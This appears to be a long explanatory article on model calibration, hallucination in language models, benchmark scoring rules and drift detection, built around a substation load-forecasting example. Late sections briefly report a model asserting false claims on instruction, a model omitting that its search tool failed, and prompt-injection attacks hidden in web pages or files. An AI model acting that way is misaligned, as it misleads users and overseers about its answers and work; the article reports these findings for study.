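This loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true frequency, so it does not by itself cause overconfidence. If identical inputs precede an overload in 30% of hours, the average loss is $-0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.3$. But a large training set contains few identical inputs, and each example is labeled only yes or no, so a flexible enough network can separate all the yes examples from the no examples. Doubling every score then lowers the training loss without changing any answer. This raises a prediction made with 88% confidence to 98%, even when it is a wrong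 answer on new data.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of networks that classified images and documents. On a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 0.049, while a much more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165. Most of the networks they tested fell between 0.04 and 0.10. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and weaker penalties on large parameters, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features were the cause. Late in the training of one network, log loss on test data rose because the network's stated probabilities were getting worse, even though its share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%.

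Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the scores by one number $T$, which engineers choose so that the probabilities fit some held-out examples. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For the 110-layer network, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.165 to 0.013. The method assumes that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution.

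### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect a model to become less sure as its inputs get stranger. A model with a single input shows why the opposite can happen. Suppose engineers at the first substation fit a logistic model, the two-class formula with a straight line for $d$, to predict overloads from the temperature $T$ in °C:

$$P(\text{overload}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = -\tfrac{1}{2}(T + 10) .$$

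The training data contain no hour below −15 °C, where the model gives a probability of 92%. At −20 °C it gives 99.3%, and at −30 °C 99.995%. If the thermometer breaks and wrongly reads −40 °C, the model gives 99.99997%. This happens because the model's score keeps rising in a straight line as the temperature falls, even beyond the data, and the formula converts a higher score into a probability closer to 100%. The network operator might close factories below −18 °C, which would reduce the load, but the model could not have learned this because the training data include no hours that cold.

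*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of neural network behaves the same way. These networks alternate linear steps with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

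To follow the proof, take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. It cannot re-enter a region that it has left, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many of them. After some distance it must therefore stay in one region for good. There the score of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k ,$$

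with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The differences between the scores now grow in proportion to $\alpha$, just as they did along the temperature axis, so the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 100%. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region. Temperature scaling does not prevent the effect, because dividing by a fixed $T$ only means that $\alpha$ has to grow further.

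The theorem describes the limit far from the data, and confidence may still dip before then. It also applies only to piecewise linear networks. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, where each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, all the scores fade to zero far from the data, so confidence falls to $1/K$, an even split. The theorem also does not apply to transformers, the design behind most current language models, because they are not piecewise linear.

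Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot move infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on unfamiliar images. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, of which it classified 91% correctly. Its average confidence was 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 82% on random noise. Confidence split evenly across the ten classes would have been 10%. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the proper test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

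Training the network to assign equal probability to every class on noise lowered its confidence on noise to 10% without raising its test error. Its confidence on house numbers also fell, to 26%. But its confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of 100 other kinds of object, which resembled its training data more than the noise or house numbers did.

### Calibration on familiar and on shifted images

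Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the largest early test of calibration under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on two image collections and distorted the test images in 16 ways, including blur, each at five levels of intensity. They also tested models on news posts and on predicting clicks on advertisements. In the advertisement data, they replaced a growing share of the category labels at random. The table gives the ECE over the distorted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

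| Data | | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| | upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

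Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration got worse with stronger shifts under every method they tested. Temperature scaling helped on images, though less as the distortion grew, and it slightly hurt on the advertisement data. They concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

The reason lies in the definition. Calibration is an average over a population of inputs, and it can change when the population does, even if the model and every relation in the world stay the same. Suppose the substation's overload model states 90% confidence in two kinds of hour. In ordinary hours it is right 95% of the time, and in very cold ones 55%. If seven out of eight such hours in the test data are ordinary, the model is right in

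$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 95\% + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 55\% = 90\%$$

of them, which is perfect calibration. In a winter when half of them are very cold, it is right in only 75%, and it still states 90%. A calibration test on the original mix could not have revealed this, because the errors for the two kinds of hour cancelled out.

More recent studies contradict the common claim that modern networks are always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three designs from the early 2020s and found that the newer ones were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, so its average confidence was probably about 77%. An older transformer network was right on 81.8% but had an ECE of only 0.038.

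When Hekler and colleagues distorted the images, the newer models' accuracy fell but their ECE improved. This improvement overstates the models' robustness because it comes partly from two errors cancelling. Suppose a distortion lowers a model's accuracy from 86% to 70% and its average confidence from 77% to 68%. Its confidence has fallen by much less than its accuracy, as it would in an overconfident model. But because its confidence started too low, the gap between the two has shrunk from 9 points to 2.

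The same arithmetic explains why a correction can make calibration worse. If temperature scaling first raises the model's confidence on familiar images to 86%, and the distortion again lowers it by 9 points, the model ends up at 77% confidence and 70% accuracy. This 7-point gap is larger than it would have been without the correction. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect with a model called EVA, whose ECE at the two strongest levels of distortion was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

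The newer models' advantage also depended on the kind of image. After Hekler and colleagues retrained two of the newer designs on photographs of skin lesions, distorting the images raised both calibration error and classification error, as in older studies. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on huge numbers of photographs similar to those in the earlier tests, rather than to the networks' design.

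Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real changes in data instead of artificial distortions. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, with shifts such as a new hospital scanner, a different way of staining tissue or wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, and the larger size of those models did not explain the difference. But adjustments that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data. For classifiers trained from scratch, this trade-off appeared on five of the eight tasks. A likely reason is that many adjustments lower confidence on all data, which improves calibration where accuracy has dropped but worsens it where accuracy hasn't.

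Pretraining on images from the right field doesn't guarantee reliable confidence either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial images. All but one were pretrained, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of each. On two collections of ordinary colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) was 0.023 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial data and 0.024 for general-purpose ones. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, it rose to 0.44 for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial data, which became far more overconfident than the general-purpose networks, at 0.25. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy averaged 15%, and a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have withheld almost none.

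Lehmann and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations of clear and cloudy images. The specialist networks' representations changed less when clouds appeared, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A classifier on top of such a network receives numbers much like those for a clear image, so it returns a level of confidence suited to a clear image. Hein and colleagues' theorem covers a different cause of misplaced confidence, in which an extreme input leads to extreme scores.

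### The intervals of pretrained forecasters

Time-series foundation models give the clearest evidence against the claim that predictive models are generally overconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from the satellite study with the same short title, tested five of these models on six datasets, including shop sales, heart rates and reported crimes. For each of nine probabilities from 10% to 90%, a model forecasts a value that the outcome should stay below with that probability. The calibration error is the average gap between each probability and the share of outcomes that actually stayed below the forecast value.

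The errors were mostly close to 0.05 or lower, and the models' intervals were not generally too narrow or too wide. Two older methods, trained separately on each dataset, were consistently underconfident. The exception was a dataset of monthly patent counts, on which every model was overconfident.

Adler and colleagues suggest that these forecasters avoid the overconfidence of image and text models because their training directly rewards accurate quantiles. That can't be the whole explanation, since the log loss used to train image and text models also rewards accurate probabilities. The forecasters may also avoid overconfidence because future values are noisy and the pretraining datasets are very large, which makes the outcomes hard to memorise.

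Overconfidence did appear in long-range forecasts. Some models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To go further, the standard versions of Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM add their own central forecast to the history, as if it were a real reading, and start again. Each restart discards the uncertainty that has built up. Suppose the load changes from day to day by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 MW. Four days ahead, the forecast error has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{4} = 20$ MW. A model that restarts every day still uses 10 MW, so its 90% interval covers only 59% of outcomes. Adler and colleagues tried two more refined ways of restarting, but the long-range forecasts were still overconfident, especially when the model had to restart often.

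*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is a much larger test, with 14 models and 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency. Eight of the models had average calibration errors of about 0.05, in line with the earlier result. Errors were higher for Chronos-2 (0.064), TimesFM 2.5 (0.074), and Sundial (0.147). Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Newer models were not always better calibrated, since Chronos-2 did slightly worse than its predecessor Chronos-Bolt.

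The average also conceals errors that cancel, as in the example of ordinary and very cold hours. Calibration error was 40% higher on average when measured separately for each step of the forecast. Other errors depended on what the model forecast. On hourly air pollution data, a small version of the model Moirai looked well calibrated overall, but when it forecast a pollution peak, 27% of outcomes fell below a level that only 10% should have fallen below. Similarly, when a small version of Chronos forecast traffic congestion in Seattle, 29% of recorded speeds were above a level that only 10% should have exceeded. Both models exaggerated the extremes, and opposite errors in their other forecasts hid this in the average. A city that issues health warnings only when Moirai forecasts a pollution peak would be relying on its poorly calibrated forecasts, and a season with more peaks would make the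 average worse too.

Neither study damaged the inputs or selected periods of abrupt change, and Adler and colleagues list distribution shift as a question for future work. The 2026 study contains indirect evidence on how well calibration lasts. Its researchers corrected each model's stated levels using some of the forecasts, then measured the error on the rest. The average error fell by 67% when they drew the forecasts for the correction at random from the whole period, but by 37% when they used only the earliest fifth, as an operator would have to. Part of that difference probably reflects changes in the data between the earlier and later forecasts.

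## Why language models give false answers with confidence

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function that classifiers also use, and draws one token to add to the text. A load forecaster can display an interval beside its number, but a chatbot usually displays only text, so the user sees a date that had a probability of 1% in the same kind of sentence as one that had a probability of 99%.

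Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model had spread its probability over many dates, yet each answer gave one date without mentioning any others.

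The paper traces such answers to the statistics of the training text and to the way developers score models afterwards.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, minimizing the log loss on each next token, to produce a base model. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules that recur throughout the text. Birthdays follow no such rules, which OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates with the task of labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. However many photographs a classifier learned from, it could not work out a new dog's birthday.

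A model can therefore give someone's birthday reliably only if the training text contained it. An estimate devised by Alan Turing, and published by I. J. Good in 1953, gives the share of cases in which it did not. Suppose person $i$ is the subject of a share $p_i$ of all birthday statements, and the training text contains $N$ such statements drawn at random. The expected share of them that are the only mention of that person is

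$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1} .$$

The right-hand side is also the probability that, after $N-1$ statements, the next one is about someone new. The number of people who appear exactly once can therefore be used to estimate how often the model will be given statements about people who do not appear at all.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same sources would then concern people missing from the text, because the number of single mentions indicates how many other people the text left out. A base model imitates its sources, which nearly always give a date when they bring up a birthday, so it gives a date for the missing people too. Each of those dates has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model will therefore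 be wrong in almost 20% of all cases, even though it may well have memorised the birthdays that were mentioned only once.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit of this kind. If $s$ is the share of single mentions, then with a probability of at least 99% the error rate of the base model satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person and $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration. With the figures above and $\delta = 0$, the limit is about 18%. With only a million statements the third term alone would take off 12 percentage points, so the formula is informative only for large collections. The limit cannot be much higher, because the paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is no more than slightly above $s$.

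The same paper has a more general theorem, which covers any kind of error and connects writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from a set of $E$ plausible falsehoods. Use the language model as a classifier: call a statement true if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. If there are $V$ possible true statements, then

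$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta .$$

The proof uses the classifier's mistakes to put a lower bound on the model's error. Suppose the classifier accepts $k$ falsehoods, a share $k/E$ of the false half. The model gives each of them a probability above $1/E$, so it writes one of them at least $k/E$ of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects a share $m$ of the true half. The gap between the probability that the model puts on accepted statements and the probability that the training distribution puts on them is $\delta$, so the model puts at least $m - \delta$ of its probability on rejected statements. At most $V/E$ of this can belong to true statements, because there are only $V$ of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/E$. The rest belongs to falsehoods. The model's total error is therefore at least $k/E + m - V/E - \delta$, where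 $k/E + m$ is twice the classifier's error rate.

When nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, as with strangers' birthdays, the classifier can only guess. Its error rate is close to 50%, and the language model's error rate on those statements is close to 100%.

Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If the model put too little probability on the accepted statements as a group, scaling up all their probabilities would lower the log loss, so training tends to close the gap. A base model therefore makes these errors because it is calibrated. It correctly spreads its probability over 365 dates, but then has to write one of them. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

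### Scoring that rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" when no date stands out. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a stranger's birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

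The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine of them grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may score lower under its guide than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to take off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Right answers still earn 1 point and abstentions 0. A model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being right should expect

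$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for it. This is positive when $c(1-t) > (1-c)t$, which simplifies to $c > t$. Answering pays only above the stated threshold.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
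| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

India's engineering entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty. If a test hides it, a model that answers whenever it is at least 50% sure will lose to a more cautious one when the penalty is 9 points, and beat it when the penalty is 1. If the instructions state the penalty and how confident a model should be before answering, one model can do best at every setting. Testers can also check whether its behaviour is calibrated by raising this confidence threshold and seeing whether the share of its answers that are right rises as it should. The researchers want these instructions in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while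 prominent leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

A 2025 comparison of two OpenAI models shows that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini was slightly better, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would have scored −51 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. Both scores are below the zero that a model would get by abstaining on every question, because both models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

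### Objections and other causes

Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that this holds only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses only a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This example shows that hallucinations are not strictly inevitable, but such a system would be of little use. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs by others that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Abstaining avoids the errors but leaves more questions unanswered, and users have to decide how many they will accept.

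Another objection is that more accurate models will solve the problem. OpenAI answers that accuracy can't reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered. That is true, but a model that is wrong on one question in a thousand is far less of a problem than one that is wrong on one in four. A model also doesn't have to be large to abstain well. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether it can answer each question.

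The claim that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist is harder to assess. The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, but not how far developers, who include three of the paper's four authors, actually train for such tests. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards, so a developer can evidently reduce guessing before the benchmarks change. The comparison with o4-mini is also between two models that differ in many ways. A proper test would post-train two copies of one base model under different scoring rules, which the paper doesn't do.

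Several kinds of false answer have little to do with rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models went as high as 7. The correct number is 1. A language model may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to a poor model rather than a missing fact. They also list other causes of false answers: errors copied from the training text, problems too hard for any computer, and prompts unlike the training data. Some models answer "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" incorrectly, perhaps because the training text seldom contains that version of the riddle.

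A model can also state a falsehood when it has the right information. Anthropic reports that, when the likely harm is low, its model Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert false claims more often than other recent Claude models do. Rewarding abstention would not prevent this, because the model already has the right answer.

### Error rates in late 2026

Leading models have become much better at hard factual questions. The company Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, which began with 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining, so it corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. When the test appeared, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 on the original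 version and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 43, Artificial Analysis reported.

Artificial Analysis released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026, without the questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower than on the original because the remaining questions are harder. Average scores on the published and secret questions are almost the same, so there is little sign that models have learned the published answers.

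The ranking by accuracy is different, with Fable 5.1 first at 68% correct. Its net score of 46 implies that it answers another 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct. Together with its net score, this implies that the model is right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. The table applies the penalties of Kalai and colleagues to both models.

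| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial answer or none | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130 | 18 |

The derived figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded. They also assume that the models' answers stay the same, though a model told the threshold is 0.9 might abstain more. Still, Fable 5.1 suits someone who wants as many answers as possible and can check them. Gemini 4 Carbon is better for someone who can't check them, because when it answers these questions it is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable.

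The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide, because a model can reach a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question it would get wrong, however few it gets right. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original version was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the top score of 54 as a sign that the best models are still far from consistently reliable at recalling information. But the questions are difficult by design, and Artificial Analysis has removed the easy ones, so the score does not estimate how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user. On easy questions, the remaining problem is consistency. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get such questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored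 one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). This standard is demanding because a model that is right 99.9% of the time on a question has only a 90% chance of getting it right a hundred times in a row.

Some newer models abstain less. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, had more facts available than its competitors but also gave wrong answers more often and abstained less. Anthropic found the same pattern among its own models. Without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving its net score slightly lower. A leaderboard based on accuracy would have shown only an improvement, as the argument about scoring predicts.

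Developers' own reports are less precise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that it chose these conversations because they tend to produce hallucinations, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use, for which it gives no figure. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise the card for not always properly explaining how OpenAI ran its tests.

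Error and abstention rates do not measure calibration, which had improved in the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on agent tasks.

### Gaps and false details in the prompt

A language model's input is the prompt, which contains the user's question and any instructions or documents that come with it. The prompt can be faulty, just as the substation's temperature readings were.

Sometimes the prompt leaves out a detail the answer depends on. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Every sentence in the answer may be true. More training data would not help, because only the user knows which kind of phone they meant, so the model would have to ask. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory because they judge an answer only by the prompt and the response.

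Other prompts assume something false. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of bacterial species. The models had to say which of several groups each species belonged to, and the prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Across 11,399 responses, the models correctly answered "NA" 66% of the time and assigned the imaginary species to a group 33.6% of the time. The rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, to 92% for a small Llama model. Allowing "NA" was therefore enough for some models but barely helped others, and size didn't determine which models it helped.

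GPT-5-nano did far worse on a test that required longer answers. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives a hallucination rate of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano without web search, compared with 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Writing several paragraphs with correct sources is much harder than withholding a label from an unfamiliar name, and longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong. In the benchmark, models that reasoned more wrote longer, more detailed answers, which offset some of the benefit of reasoning.

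Giving a model access to documents reduces false answers but does not eliminate them. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that test, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, The Decoder reports that the model's share of wrong references, such as those to sources that do not exist, fell from 38.6% to 7% with search, while the share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search readily supplies a real title and address, but the model still has to describe the source accurately. A reader who only checks that the link works will miss most of the remaining errors.

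Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 with much stronger models, so the percentages are out of date. The distinction still applies, but it doesn't cover sources that are real but outdated. Suppose a maintenance assistant retrieves the manual for an older version of a pump and reports its pressure limit correctly. The answer would pass both checks, because the source is real and supports the claim, but the limit would be wrong for the pump in the plant. This is a data fault, like the stuck thermometer, and reading the document more accurately would not help.

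Retrieved text can also contain a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping a model will follow them. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on models that were writing code or using software tools. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate, with up to 15 attempts per scenario, of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

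A tool may also return nothing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The tests left out the standard instructions against deceptive behaviour that OpenAI includes in its own products. When an answer doesn't mention the missing search, the user can't tell that it lacks current information, as with a load forecast based on a frozen reading.

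### Questions about sensors and machine failures

Industrial plants have begun to test language models on interpreting strange sensor readings, a task related to the faults that damage forecasts. The main benchmark is *FailureSensorIQ* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions based on international engineering standards. According to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026), some questions name a failure, such as a worn bearing, and ask which sensor readings would probably reveal it. Others describe an unusual reading and ask which failures could have caused it. Engineers normally record these links between failures and readings in a formal analysis of failure modes. The questions cover ten types of equipment, including industrial gas turbines.

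The original study tested more than a dozen models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama and Mistral. The best commercial reasoning models scored nearly as well as human experts, but scores fell significantly when the researchers altered the questions or added distracting options. The models also lacked some information about particular machines. The drop in scores matters more for a plant than the near-expert result, because technicians will not phrase their questions the way the benchmark does.

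Extra training on the task did not remove this weakness in small models. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each on industrial reasoning, then used two altered versions of the test, one with the answer options relabeled and one with the questions reworded but their meaning kept. Accuracy fell by an average of 19 percentage points per alteration for the Llama model and 14 points for the Ministral model. An option's label has nothing to do with the machine in the question, so an answer that changes with the label can't have been based on engineering alone.

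Rewording reduced accuracy more than relabelling did, and the study concludes that language models often rely on memorised patterns. That conclusion needs some caution because the reworded version also put the options before the question. Part of the drop may come from this unfamiliar layout, which a chatbot user would not produce. However, the tests may understate how much accuracy a plant would lose with models of this size, because every test question is complete and correctly spelled. Real maintenance notes contain many typing errors and workshop abbreviations, which change the tokens the model receives.

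## Detecting unreliable predictions and correcting the stated uncertainty

A model's stated confidence may not fall when its accuracy does, so engineers usually have to add some other way to warn of failure. They can check the inputs, compare several models, keep a record of recent errors, or let the model decline to answer. These methods all depend on information that may be late, faulty or missing.

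### Input checks and drift tests

The simplest check is to examine each reading before the model receives it. Software can reject a temperature of 80 °C, flag a sensor whose reading has not changed for hours, or compare the sensor with its neighbours. The substation's thermometer, stuck at 5 °C, would pass a range check because 5 °C is an ordinary winter temperature. A comparison with a thermometer a few kilometres away would reveal the fault soon after the cold front arrived.

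Some changes are visible only in many readings together. A drift test compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, looks for the value at which the two sets differ most in the share of readings below it. Suppose 30% of the training hours were colder than 5 °C, compared with 55% of the hours in the past month, and no other temperature gives a larger gap. The test statistic is then 0.25. With 8,760 training hours and 720 recent ones, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

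$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{8760+720}{8760\times 720}} \approx 0.05 ,$$

so the test raises an alarm. But the month may simply be January. The model learned how customers behave in January, and its forecasts may be as good as ever. Comparing January with earlier Januaries would help, though the formula also assumes independent readings. Temperatures in neighbouring hours are very similar, which makes false alarms more likely still.

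Harmless drift is common in real data. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared the earlier and later halves of 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset and found that 190 of the 428 input variables had shifted, at a significance level of 0.001. Chance alone would produce less than one such shift on average. Yet the fraud model's performance did not fall consistently. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, whichever part of the distribution has moved. It also warns against repeating a test designed for a single use. If the days are independent, a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance ($1-0.95^{30}$) of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days.

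Input tests also miss pure concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes this limit, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a benchmark that confirmed it. The new solar panels at the substation do change the recent load, which is one of the inputs, so a test might react to them, but it could react in the same way to a factory closing for the holidays.

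### Monitoring with outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, an operator can monitor the model's errors. Error-based detectors such as ADWIN compare the average error in an older stretch of data with that in a newer one, and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. The operator can't tell from a rise in error alone what caused it. For example, the substation model's errors would grow after a very cold month, when retraining on the same kind of data might add little, but also after a change in customers' behaviour, when retraining is necessary.

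*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured how often input-based and error-based detectors mislead. The main test used artificial streams of 20,000 observations, some with a change halfway through. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every concept drift. DDM, an error-based detector, raised alarms in 80% of the runs without a change. Error-based detectors also reacted to covariate shift.

Oda's alternative trains two classifiers to tell old data from recent data, one using the inputs alone and the other using inputs and outcomes together. If $Z$ marks the period, the information that the data carry about it splits into two parts:

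$$I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y\mid X) .$$

The last term is zero when $P(y\mid x)$ has not changed, no matter how much the inputs have shifted. For example, at noon on a 25 °C day in June, you can't tell from the temperature alone whether the solar panels have been installed, but you can tell once you see that the load is 45 MW instead of 60 MW. If the old and recent inputs hardly overlap, the method reports that it cannot compare them.

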